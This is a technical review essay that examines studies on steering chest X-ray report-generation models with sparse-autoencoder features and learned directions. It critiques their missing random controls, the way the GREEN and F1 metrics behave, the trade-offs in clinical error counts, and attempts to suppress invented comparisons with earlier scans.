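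The instructions to GPT-4o were also slightly inconsistent. They define the off-target score as the degree to which the rest of the report "stayed unchanged", but then say that 0 means no change. The published scores follow the second definition, so the worked examples seem to have made the intended meaning clear.

Other studies suggest that language models are reasonable judges of such differences but flag too many. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, gave several models 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports that differed by a clinically significant error and 200 that differed only in harmless ways. In a single pass, GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the errors but recognised only 42.5% of the harmless differences as harmless. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 91.5% and 84.0%, so the tendency to over-flag varies a lot between models. They did not test GPT-4o, but *Evaluating Generative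 AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) compared it with the consensus of four radiologists on pairs of reports from clinical practice. GPT-4o agreed with the radiologists on whether the findings were inconsistent in 90.5% of pairs, and on whether the descriptions were inconsistent in 78.3%. In both cases it flagged slightly more pairs than they did.

An overly strict judge could explain much of the headline comparison between on-target and off-target rates, because the on-target score covers one concept while the off-target score covers everything else in the report. It can't explain invented pneumothoraces or feeding tubes described as ending in the heart.

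### Would any push have done the same?

Steering added a vector nearly half as long as the average hidden state, so almost any direction might have changed the report. Bouzid and colleagues compared their steered reports only with unsteered ones and did not report a control with random directions. If random vectors of the same length had produced off-target changes in half of the reports, the rib-fracture result would reveal little about that feature, whereas a rate of 5% would mean the feature itself was the cause.

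Experiments on general language models show that random directions have effects, but usually less consistent ones than real features. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a test of 50 random directions at each of three layers. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of them had only inconsistent effects across prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of real features.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*) compared suppressing three features together in a small Qwen model with using random directions that distorted the hidden state by the same overall amount. Suppressing the features reduced 7 of 72 outputs to placeholder text, while the random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. The random directions still cut the variety of the vocabulary by about a third.

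Steering in a random direction can even shift the output consistently one way. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of one output category, labelled "social", by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with that random direction at the same strength, the intended direction raised the rate by 23.7 points, and reversing it lowered the rate by 17.8. If the researchers had compared against no steering instead, they would have underestimated the increase and overestimated the decrease.

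The best control for MAIRA-2 may be other features from the same SAE. A vector drawn at random from all possible directions probably points in a direction that the model's hidden states never take, and it could disrupt the text for that reason alone. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing each chosen feature's direction with those of 20 other active features, keeping the size and position of the edit the same.

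Bouzid and colleagues could test this by rescoring the reports they already have. They steered with each of 67 features at the same strength on the same patients, but the judge scored each report only for the concept used to steer it. Scoring the reports steered toward scoliosis for pleural effusion, for example, would show how often an effusion appears when the model is steered toward something else. To show a specific effect, the effusion feature would have to produce effusions more often than that.

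Testing a range of strengths would also help. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested steering methods on general language models at many strengths and plotted the intended effect against the side effects. The two usually grew together, but some weak edits improved the model's performance on unrelated measures. A strength of 10 might be far outside the normal range of one MAIRA-2 feature and well within that of another, so using one strength for all 67 may have made some features look worse than they are.

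### Why adding and removing succeed together

Features that were good at adding their concept were usually good at removing it too. Across the 67 features, the rank correlation between on-target success at +10 and at −10 was 0.90. Bouzid and colleagues infer that the features stay approximately linear far below their normal operating values. An SAE feature's value is never negative, so a strong negative push moves the hidden state where the feature alone never would. If the model still responds in proportion there, the direction controls the concept better than the SAE's training gives reason to assume.

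The correlation is weak evidence for this because it compares features with each other and doesn't measure how any one feature responds. Suppose three features add their concept in 30%, 20% and 10% of reports and remove it in 3%, 2% and 1%. The rank correlation is 1, although adding succeeds ten times as often as removing.

Several other things could make the rankings agree. Some labels are easier to satisfy than others. "Cardiopulmonary findings suggesting congestion, cardiomegaly, or pleural effusion" covers something in a large share of reports, so almost any change to the heart or the pleura would count, in either direction. A feature for changes in the position of a Swan-Ganz catheter (a thin tube that measures pressures in the heart) rarely has a chance to succeed in either direction. The same judge also applied the same label to the same patients both times, so any quirks in its judgments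 would affect both rankings. Some directions may disrupt reports more than others, whatever the sign, and change their own concept by accident more often. The off-target rates at +10 and −10 correlate at 0.71, which fits that explanation fairly well. The 67 features are also not fully independent. For example, three of the candidates concern a tortuous aorta.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature whose effect was clearly not linear. Its label described AI self-disclaimers, which the unsteered model gave in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature did not make the disclaimers more frequent. At half the highest strength, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest strength the disclaimers vanished. A similar sweep in MAIRA-2 would test linearity directly by measuring the probability of the word "effusion"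 at a fixed point in the report for strengths from −10 to 10.

### Was this really the best case?

Bouzid and colleagues chose most of the features for the quality of their labels, which may have been the wrong criterion. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a study of Google's Gemma 2 models, scored features separately on how well their apparent meaning matched the text that activates them and how well it matched their effect on the output. Features that scored well on the second measure, called output features, were much more effective for steering than features that scored well only on the first, even when the latter seemed relevant to the concept. Bouzid and colleagues removed a few features that obviously did not affect the output, and they suggest searching for output features in future. They also found that frequently active features steer better (a rank correlation of 0.40 among the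 50 features selected on label quality alone), which again suggests that label quality was not the best guide.

The SAE itself contains a mistake. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest group of features should come first, but Bouzid and colleagues discovered that they had reversed the group sizes by accident. These are the numbers of features in each successive reconstruction, worked out from the fractions they list:

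| Reconstruction | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Second | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Third | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| Fourth | 8,192 | 15,360 |
| Fifth | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Because 8,192 features were available from the start, training put little pressure on the SAE to form broad concepts, and it probably behaved much like an ordinary SAE. This could partly explain the many near-duplicate labels. If several features share the concept of an effusion, steering only one of them may be a poor way to add or remove that finding.

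Bouzid and colleagues think the mistake slightly reduced the quality of the labels. They doubt it affected steering much, because they saw no strong link between a feature's label score and its steering success. But nearly all the features they steered with had high label scores, so a link would have been hard to detect. They promised to measure the effect in a revision, but none seems to have appeared. Microsoft's publication record for their work, last modified in February 2026, lists only the workshop paper and the preprint.

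A second discrepancy is harmless. The text describes an SAE with four times as many features as the hidden state has numbers (4 × 4,096 = 16,384). A table in the appendix gives the factor as eight (32,768 features). Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE* confirms that the study mainly used the factor of four, though Microsoft also released versions with factors of two and eight. The card lists the same reversed group sizes for the released SAEs, so researchers who download them to repeat the experiment will make the same mistake.

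## Can steering reduce the number of clinical errors?

In the most direct test so far, steering reduced one kind of error but increased others. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered three chest X-ray models with features chosen for their measured effect on errors, and the average GREEN score rose in all three. They published error counts for only one model, RadVLM. On the main test set, RadVLM missed fewer findings after steering but reported more false ones, and its total number of clinically significant errors rose by 4%.

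### Higher scores in three models

The researchers suppressed features whose removal had reduced errors in the causal screen and boosted those whose removal had increased them. After RadVLM, they repeated the whole procedure for LLaVA-Rad, which has 7 billion parameters, and for CheXOne, which has 3 billion and had already gone through reinforcement learning. On the validation studies, RadVLM did best at a steering strength of 0.2 with the top 20 features, LLaVA-Rad at 0.5 with the top 10, and CheXOne at 0.5 with the top 100. Each steered model then wrote reports for 3,314 test studies from MIMIC-CXR. Every study had one frontal image and a reference report from which mentions of earlier studies had been removed.

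| Model | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 21.0 | 47.7 → 50.3 | 1.193 → 1.159 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 → 31.4 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 1.374 → 1.276 |
| CheXOne | 22.3 → 24.9 | 18.9 → 20.2 | 35.5 → 38.7 | 1.339 → 1.237 |

The first three scores are out of 100. All of them improved except LLaVA-Rad's CheXbert F1. The GREEN gains are small, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues resampled the test reports 10,000 times and found that the choice of patients was very unlikely to explain these gains (p < 0.001 for each model).

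Their headline figures are larger because they measure a composite of 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph, 20% CheXbert and 10% BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity. The composite rose by 5.4% for RadVLM, 7.2% for LLaVA-Rad and 17.0% for CheXOne, relative to each model's starting score. The CheXOne figure looks wrong, because they list its unsteered composite as 25.0 but the components they list give 26.6. With that baseline, the gain is about 10%.

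### What happened to RadVLM's errors

| Significant errors in 3,314 reports | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| Invented comparison | 194 | 136 | −58 |
| Missing comparison | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

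Steering reduced missing findings by 8%, or about one in every five reports, but increased false findings by 21%, or about one in every three reports.

The recipe targeted the first four types of error in the table, but three of them became more common. This is a poor result for the feature lists because, according to the screen, weakening the suppressed features and strengthening the boosted ones should both have reduced the targeted errors.

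The same trade-off may have occurred with LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. Their GREEN scores rose more than RadVLM's, but without error counts we can't tell whether their reports contained fewer errors.

### How GREEN can rise when errors rise

GREEN is M / (M + E), where M is the number of matched findings and E the number of significant errors. When a model recovers a missing finding, M goes up by one and E goes down by one, so the bottom of the fraction stays the same. Suppose the model also makes k new errors. The score breaks even when

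(M + 1) / (M + E + k) = M / (M + E)

which simplifies to

k = (M + E) / M = 1 / GREEN

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues don't give this break-even point, but it can be calculated from the formula they use. At RadVLM's starting score of 0.277, it is about 3.6 new errors per recovered finding.

For example, a report with 5 matches and 13 errors scores 5/18, or 0.278. Recovering one finding raises the score to 6/18 (0.333). If the report also gains three new errors, the score falls to 6/21 (0.286), which is still higher than at the start. A fourth new error lowers it to 6/22 (0.273), below the starting score.

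In RadVLM, false findings and errors of location and severity rose by 1,352 in total, while missing findings fell by 654. If all 654 became matches, that is 2.1 new errors per recovered finding, well below 3.6. But some may have become other errors instead, for example if the steered model mentioned the finding but put it in the wrong lung. In the worst case, all 240 extra errors of location and severity arose this way. Then 414 findings became matches and false findings rose by 1,112, or 2.7 per match, and the score would still rise.

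In their explanation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues mistakenly write that a recovered finding also subtracts one from the denominator of GREEN, and therefore changes the score about twice as much as a new error does. By their own formula, the denominator stays the same and a recovered finding changes the score about 3.6 times as much. At two to one, the 2.1 new errors per recovered finding would have cancelled the gain.

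The published figure is the average of individual reports' scores, so the break-even point applies to each report separately. It is highest for the lowest-scoring reports, at five new errors for a report that scores 0.2 but only two for one that scores 0.5. A report with no matches scores zero, so its first match raises the score however many errors the model adds.

GREEN's plain error count tracks radiologists' counts more closely than the GREEN score does, but it may not be a better guide to report quality. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) compared both with the number of significant errors that six radiologists had counted. Across four sets of reports, the rank correlation was 0.71 to 0.80 for the error count and 0.62 to 0.70 for the score. This comparison favours the error count because the radiologists were also counting errors. When Ostmeier and colleagues asked two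 radiologists which of two reports they preferred, the score matched their choice 62% of the time and the error count 57%, a difference well within the margin of error. On this evidence, a report with a higher score and more errors could be better or worse.

### More complete reports, or more hallucinations?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues set out to reduce hallucinations, but false findings, the usual measure of hallucination, rose by a fifth with steering. The simpler interpretation is that steering made the model hallucinate more, though they interpret the result as a shift toward more complete reports, with some repeated template phrases as a side effect.

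The researchers' main argument is that RadGraph F1 and CheXbert F1 rose too. They say this would not happen if the model were trading missing findings for unrelated false ones. However, an F1 score can rise even when most of the added findings are wrong. Write it as

F1 = 2C / (P + R)

where C is the number of correct labels, P the number of labels in the generated reports and R the number in the references. Adding one more label, with a probability p of being correct, raises the expected score if p is greater than C / (P + R), which is half the current F1. RadVLM's CheXbert F1 was 0.477, so any label with more than a 24% chance of being right would help. The model could add three wrong diseases for every right one and still gain slightly. The rise in F1 shows that some of the added content was correct, but the share could be small.

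Their second argument is that three features explain the extra false findings. One is active when the model gets stuck repeating a phrase, such as "There is a prosthetic aortic valve". The other two, the template features, are active on stock descriptions of normal anatomy. This explanation doesn't fit the data well. The repetition feature was active in 43 of 9,951 validation reports, and at that rate it would be active in about 14 test reports. One of the template features was active in only 290 validation reports, although the researchers describe both as active in nearly all. All three are also boost features. Switching them off increased false findings, so amplifying them should have reduced false findings.

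The way GREEN counts errors gives their reading some support. GREEN can count a misplaced statement that something is normal as a "false finding". In one case that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues reproduce, the patient had a dialysis catheter and no lung disease, and GREEN marked "The lungs are clear" as a false finding. Some of the 1,112 are probably harmless statements like this one.

The same applies to the gains. Ostmeier and colleagues trained GREEN on examples in which "Costophrenic sinuses are clear" counts as a matched finding, so a model can raise its score by listing more normal anatomy. *RadAgent* (2026), which describes a system for reading chest CT scans, reports a "pronounced length bias" in GREEN for this reason. A template that lists many normal findings can score well while missing the disease. Several of the boosted features in RadVLM respond to this kind of text. Nooralahzadeh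 and colleagues don't report whether the steered reports were longer. This matters because Wang and Li found that the length of a model's answer alone predicts its risk of hallucination.

GREEN's output names every error it counts, so the researchers could sort the 654 and the 1,112 into diseases, devices and normal anatomy without generating a single new report. They could also rescore the reports with CRIMSON, the measure that Baharoon and colleagues built. It ignores normal findings and gives each abnormal one a weight, from 0 for harmless age-related changes to 1 for emergencies. The score is roughly

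(weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

In this score, a recovered finding and a false finding of equal weight cancel out, so steering breaks even when it adds one false finding for each one it recovers. If all the findings that steering recovered or falsely added in RadVLM's reports were abnormal and equally serious on average, steering would have lowered the score. If most of the false findings were statements about normal anatomy, steering would have raised it.

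Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which three radiologists agreed on how to rank several reports. GREEN ranked the reports correctly in 10 cases, but in none of the three about penalising false findings. CRIMSON ranked them correctly in all 30, but this is weaker evidence because the same team designed both the measure and the test. RadCliQ was correct in all three false-finding cases, and RadCliQ scores improved in all three steered models. This favours steering, though the improvement for RadVLM was under 3%.

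### A second set of X-rays

The results look better on IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana University. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran RadVLM on 3,307 of its studies with the same features and strength as before, and GREEN rose from 49.7 to 53.6. This time steering reduced the total number of errors, from 9,565 to 8,852. Missing findings fell by 850, while false findings rose by 223.

But CheXbert F1 fell from 49.2 to 47.0. CheXbert is the score most closely tied to disease, since it mostly checks whether two reports name the same common abnormalities. It also depends less on wording. When Jeong and colleagues reworded reference reports, CheXbert F1 was one of only two measures out of nine for which the clear differences between models hardly changed. GREEN changed more, partly because it counts normal findings. The steered reports therefore probably matched more of the normal statements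 in the references but named the diseases slightly less accurately. Alternatively, the recovered findings may have been real abnormalities outside CheXbert's 14 labels.

One of the published cases shows how the first could happen. The radiologist described a heart of borderline size and a dense nodule in the right lower lung, probably left by an old infection. The unsteered model produced a report with clear lungs and a normal heart, which scored 0. The steered model produced one with clear lungs and a heart "top normal in size", which scored 0.75. Both reports missed the nodule. The only sentence that GREEN marked as matching was a list of findings absent from the lungs.

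Two other cases are clear improvements. In one, steering removed a false finding of an enlarged heart from a healthy patient's report. In the other, it added the dialysis catheter that the unsteered model had left out, along with the position of its tip.

Steering also made the report worse in two cases. One patient had a catheter under the collarbone and an otherwise normal X-ray. The unsteered report was correct and scored 1.00, while the steered report included a pleural effusion and atelectasis that the patient didn't have, and scored 0.20. In the other case, the model correctly reported an enlarged heart both times but added a compressed vertebra after steering, and the score fell from 1.00 to 0.50. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they show that steering can introduce errors but not how often it does.

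Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the features are properties of the model rather than of the data used to find them. The result shows that the recipe can raise RadVLM's GREEN score on another hospital's patients, but the researchers did not test the other two models on IU-Xray.

### Lists that work against each other

RadVLM's trade-off may come partly from how the researchers handled features that appeared on both lists. They always suppressed these features to minimise hallucinations.

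Feature 30874 at layer 20 shows how that can backfire. Switching it off reduced missing findings by 0.14 per report but increased false findings by 0.33, the largest increase at that layer. The rule suppresses this feature because switching it off reduced missing findings, but suppressing it should also increase false findings.

The rule also suppresses feature 1925 at layer 16. Removing this feature led to more missing findings but fewer location errors. The feature responds to incidental findings such as old rib fractures, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues identify it as having the largest boost effect.

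They take such conflicts as evidence that each feature has a specific role for each type of error. I think many of the conflicts have a simpler explanation. A finding that the model leaves out can't have the wrong location or severity, so any edit that makes the model omit findings will tend to reduce those errors. Feature 23148 at layer 8 (0.37 more missing findings, 0.10 fewer severity errors) and feature 15720 at layer 24 (0.27 more and 0.09 fewer) fit this pattern. Layer 16 as a whole also fits it, since switching off 397 of the 500 candidates increased missing findings and switching off 450 reduced severity errors.

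At layer 24, switching off nearly every feature increased false findings. If this wasn't chance, the most likely cause is general damage, since removing almost anything the model normally uses could make its reports worse. In that case, these features would be useful to the model without having any particular connection to hallucination.

### How much of the screen is chance?

To estimate how large a change chance alone could produce in the screen, suppose switching off a useless feature randomly adds or removes one false finding in 30 of the 100 reports. The average change per report then has a standard error of √30 / 100, or about 0.055. Among 500 useless features, the most extreme average change would typically be about three standard errors from zero, at −0.16 or +0.16.

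At layer 16, the best features to suppress scored −0.16 for false findings, −0.11 for wrong severity, and −0.09 for both missing findings and wrong location. The strongest boost effects are larger, reaching +0.30 for false findings and +0.37 for missing ones. The figure of 30 reports is only a guess, and some suppress effects at other layers are larger (−0.26 at layer 8). Still, many features on the suppress lists could be there by chance, while the strongest boost features probably have real effects.

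The written interpretations of the features don't add much confidence, because one of them fits opposite results equally well and so explains neither. Feature 4240 at layer 16 is active on closing lists such as "No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia." Its measured effect on location errors is −0.09, which means fewer errors when it is off. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say this in one passage. In another, they give the same number but write that switching the feature off produces more location errors, which they say is what one would expect from a template that is often useful. Only the first statement agrees with their definition.

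They also sort the features into good habits to boost and template traps to suppress, but the text that activates the two groups can look nearly the same. They call feature 16965, which is active on sentences like "There is no evidence of pneumothorax", a habit of careful reporting. They call feature 4240 a trap, though it is active on the same kind of denial in fewer words. The labels seem to follow from the sign of the measured effect.

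### The missing control

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report no comparison with random features. The obvious control is to draw the same number of features at random from the 500 candidates at each layer, then suppress and boost them at the same strength. If that also raised RadVLM's GREEN score by a point, the gain would have little to do with the screen. The random features should get the same search for the best strength and list length, because trying dozens of settings can turn up a good score by chance. A second control would boost the features the recipe suppresses and suppress the ones it boosts. If the researchers are right about what the two lists contain, this should make the reports worse.

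Work on general language models shows why such controls matter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or models could interpret the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely the features could edit the model's behaviour. Good results on such tests therefore don't prove that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

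Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions, a few of them common and most rare, and checked how many each kind of SAE recovered. The Top-K SAE, the kind used on RadVLM, recovered 43%, while the other three kinds recovered 7% to 9%. All four mostly recovered the common directions. If the same holds for RadVLM, its SAEs may have no clean feature for a rare finding, even though the researchers selected the 3,000 training studies to include rare findings.

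### Why boost effects look alike across models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also asked whether the three models share the same features. Feature 500 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 in another, so they compared the features by their effects. For each model and layer, they took up to 100 features from the boost lists and up to 100 from the suppress lists, and summarised each group in two ways.

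One summary lists the average effect that switching off a feature has on each of the four types of error. These lists were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. The other summary gives the share of features whose main effect is on each type of error. These shares were compared with a weighted Jaccard score, which adds up the smaller of the two models' shares for each type and divides by the sum of the larger shares. For example, if the shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% in one model and 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% in another, the score is 90/110, or 0.82.

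| Weighted Jaccard score | Boost features | Suppress features |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The gap between boost and suppress features is wider in cosine similarity, which is 0.91 to 0.95 for the boost features and as low as 0.25 for the suppress features. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap for the Jaccard score of RadVLM and CheXOne (0.45 to 0.71 for suppress features and 0.56 to 0.94 for boost features), although the researchers say that they never overlap. Each interval is calculated from only four values, one per layer.

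Their explanation is that good reporting habits are common to the whole profession, so every model learns them, while each model picks up its own bad templates from its training. This is possible, but the comparison can't show it. The comparison measures only which types of error the features affect, so two models could score 1 without sharing any concepts.

General damage to the models would produce the same pattern. Removing a boost feature makes reports worse by definition, and worse reports mostly have more false and missing findings, which already made up 86% of RadVLM's errors. Any two models would then have similar averages. For example, if the effects on false findings, missing findings, location and severity were (0.15, 0.15, 0, −0.02) in one model and (0.20, 0.10, 0.01, −0.03) in another, their cosine similarity would be 0.95. The models would not need to share any mechanism for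 this to happen, as long as damage made both of them worse.

Chance would explain why the suppress features differ between models. If many of them made the list by luck, their average effects would depend largely on which errors were common in each model's 100 unedited reports, and there would be no reason to expect those effects to agree across models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues advise finding suppress features separately for each model, which is sensible under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, they could run the screen twice on RadVLM, with different patients each time. If the two suppress lists resembled each other no more than they resemble CheXOne's, the differences between models would be mostly due to chance.

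## Can steering stop a model from citing earlier scans it has not seen?

Steering has reduced invented comparisons but has not eliminated them. They became rarer in RadVLM's reports under steering aimed at other errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) targeted invented comparisons directly in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. In their main test, steering cut the number of sentences with comparison words by about a quarter. Accuracy on disease labels also appeared to rise sharply, but most of that rise also occurred at a steering strength of zero.

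### Why models write "unchanged" about a single image

In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "worse", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. The count is rough because the most common keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine". But it is close to the 75% that Bannur and colleagues measured with a language model that was 98% accurate on 100 test reports. In *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, Bannur, Hyland and colleagues (2023) counted only reports that describe how a particular finding has changed, and got about 40%.

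A model trained on one image per report has to predict the word "unchanged" without seeing the earlier scan the radiologist used for comparison. The image alone doesn't show whether the next word should be "unchanged" or "worse", so the model learns how often each word follows the text so far. It then writes these words even when the patient has no earlier scan.

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of MedGemma-4B, one trained on single images and the other trained with earlier studies and clinical notes included. When given only an image, the first version used words like "new" or "stable" in 43.8% of impressions and 22.9% of findings sections, while the second used them in 25.8% and 10.7%. Seeing earlier studies during training apparently teaches a model when to leave comparisons out, though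 not reliably.

### How Li and colleagues built the direction

The method starts from pairs of impressions for the same X-ray. Each pair contains the radiologist's original and a version from a cleaned copy of MIMIC-CXR, in which software by Ramesh and colleagues had deleted references to earlier exams. Li and colleagues found 84,631 pairs that differed and used 5,000 of them.

For each pair, they ran the model on the image with each version of the text. They recorded the hidden state of the last token at every decoder layer, joined these into one long list z, and subtracted:

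δ = z(with history) − z(without history)

A language model then split the original reports into separate findings and sorted them into classes of change, such as improved, worsened, unchanged and device-related. The direction for each class was the first principal component of the differences in that class.

The next step is a QR factorisation, which replaces the class directions v₁, v₂, … with new ones, q₁, q₂, …, that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The first direction stays as it is. From the second, QR subtracts whatever lies along the first, then rescales the remainder:

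q₁ = v₁

q₂ = [v₂ − (v₂ · q₁) q₁], scaled to length 1

Li and colleagues removed from each later direction any overlap with all the earlier ones. They then averaged the resulting directions and scaled the average to length 1 to get the steering direction d.

The edit changes the direction of a hidden state but keeps its length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × [h/‖h‖ + λd, scaled to length 1]

The strength λ is negative, to push away from comparisons. For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, d = (1, 0) and λ = −0.3, then dividing h by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), adding λd gives (0.3, 0.8), and restoring the length gives (1.76, 4.68). The second number grew by 17% although d is zero in that position. Keeping the length fixed protects later layers from hidden states of unusual size, but weakening one component then strengthens the others.

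### What happened to the reports

The main test used BiomedGPT, a model whose decoder consults the image through separate attention steps in its layers. Li and colleagues tried the edit in several places, and it worked best on the outputs of the attention modules. They tested 1,000 cases from each dataset and used three main measures:

- The FilBERT score is the estimated probability that a report refers to an earlier exam. It comes from a classifier that Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned on a set of only 103 hand-edited reports, a fifth of which they held out for testing. Its accuracy there was 90.7%.
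- The cue-word share is the fraction of the text made up of words like "stable", "prior" or "worsened".
- CheXpert macro-F1 is the disease-label F1, averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Dataset, place of edit and λ | FilBERT score | Cue-word share | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, attention, −0.3 | 0.2373 → 0.1889 | 0.0081 → 0.0079 | 0.2242 → 0.3208 |
| CheXpert Plus, attention, −0.5 | 0.2230 → 0.1532 | 0.1576 → 0.1720 | 0.3030 → 0.3234 |
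| CheXpert Plus, all layers, −0.2 | 0.2230 → 0.1629 | 0.1576 → 0.1376 | 0.3030 → 0.3076 |
| IU-Xray, attention, −0.1 | 0.1980 → 0.1881 | 0.1663 → 0.1443 | 0.4115 → 0.4335 |
| IU-Xray, all layers, −0.1 | 0.1980 → 0.1241 | 0.1663 → 0.1195 | 0.4115 → 0.4162 |

(In one passage, Li and colleagues define the classifier's output as the probability of *no* history, but their tables and conclusions treat a lower score as better.)

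The FilBERT score fell on all three datasets, by up to 37%, even though the direction came from MIMIC-CXR alone. This is good evidence that the direction captures something general about comparison language. However, the strength and location of the edit did not transfer between datasets. Li and colleagues report the best setting for each dataset and don't mention choosing it on a separate group of patients, so the results may somewhat overstate the effect.

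The other measures are less consistent. On MIMIC-CXR, the number of sentences with a cue word fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, but the cue-word share barely changed. Both would happen if steering only made the reports shorter. On CheXpert Plus, the attention edit lowered the FilBERT score by 31%, but the cue-word share rose and the number of cue sentences fell by only 2%. That setting should not count as an improvement under Li and colleagues' own selection rule, which requires a lower cue-word share.

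Some of the cue-word shares are almost certainly wrong. Unsteered reports on CheXpert Plus averaged 0.18 sentences with a cue word, so at most about 18% of reports contained one. Those reports would have to consist almost entirely of cue words for the average share to be 0.158.

The cue list is also too broad. It includes "chronic", "larger", "more" and "less", which a radiologist can use to describe a single image, as in "the left effusion is larger than the right".

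### Why would label accuracy rise?

Steering raised macro-F1 from 0.2242 to 0.3208. Removing only the comparisons should hardly affect this score, because "unchanged pleural effusion" and "pleural effusion" have the same disease label. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to make comparisons had been masking information it had extracted from the image.

Another row of their results points to a problem with the baseline. In one variant, they inserted the direction as an extra token at the start of the text, with a strength of zero. The FilBERT score and cue-word share matched those of the unsteered model to four decimal places, as they should if the reports were the same. But macro-F1 was 0.2950, an increase over the baseline equal to about three-quarters of the headline gain.

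On MIMIC-CXR, every run with the QR direction scored at least 0.29, even one that barely changed the FilBERT score, while all the runs with other directions scored between 0.17 and 0.23. The researchers may have scored the two groups differently or on different cases. The best edit gained 0.026 over the zero-strength run, close to the 0.020 and 0.022 that the attention edit gained on the other two datasets. A true gain of about 0.02 therefore seems more believable than one of 0.10.

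Changes in wording could produce a gain of that size. The labeller from *CheXpert* (2019) uses rules to mark each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, and Li and colleagues counted uncertain findings as absent. If steering changes "possible edema" to "mild edema", the label changes from absent to present. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) reports that the labeller's F1 for atelectasis was 0.30 with uncertain findings counted as absent and 0.51 with them counted as present. The rules also miss some phrasings. In an example from *CheXbert* (2020), the labeller missed "Heart is mildly enlarged" because it searches for "the heart" or "heart size".

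In the published cases, steering did much more than delete comparisons. In the first, the unsteered impression described a moderate-to-large left effusion that had increased, a small right effusion, stable edema, a severely enlarged heart and pacemaker leads. The full steered impression was "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions." This is closer to the radiologist's brief impression, and F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.95, but it no longer mentions the enlarged heart, the pacemaker leads or the difference in size between the effusions.

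In the fourth case, the patient had pulmonary edema, small effusions, and free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel. Both the steered and unsteered reports missed the air. Steering removed the mention of edema but correctly changed the description of the effusions from large to small. The steered report also placed a catheter tip in a different vein. F1 still rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.85.

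Li and colleagues also support their explanation with attention maps. When BiomedGPT wrote "endotracheal", its attention concentrated on the windpipe, but for "unchanged" and "stable" it was spread out. They conclude that comparison words come from language habits rather than the image. This is probably true, but the maps are weak evidence, since "unchanged" has no particular location in an X-ray even when a radiologist uses it correctly.

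### Does QR separate style from clinical content?

QR makes the class directions orthogonal only to one another. Its input includes no directions for clinical findings, so it cannot remove those directions from the final one. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the final direction as orthogonal to the findings.

A small example shows what it does instead. Suppose the first axis is clinical content found only in the "worsened" class, the second is content found only in "improved", and the third is the comparison style that both share:

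v₁ = (1, 0, 1)/√2

v₂ = (0, 1, 1)/√2

An ideal steering direction would be (0, 0, 1). The table gives the direction each method finds, scaled to length 1, so the last column is also the cosine with the ideal direction.

| Method | "Worsened" content | "Improved" content | Shared style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of v₁ and v₂ | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| QR with v₁ first, then average | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
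| QR with v₂ first, then average | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

QR does slightly worse than the plain average because v₁ and v₂ mainly share the style, and QR subtracts that shared part from v₂. The result also depends on which class comes first. This order is arbitrary, but it determines which clinical content the edit will disturb most.

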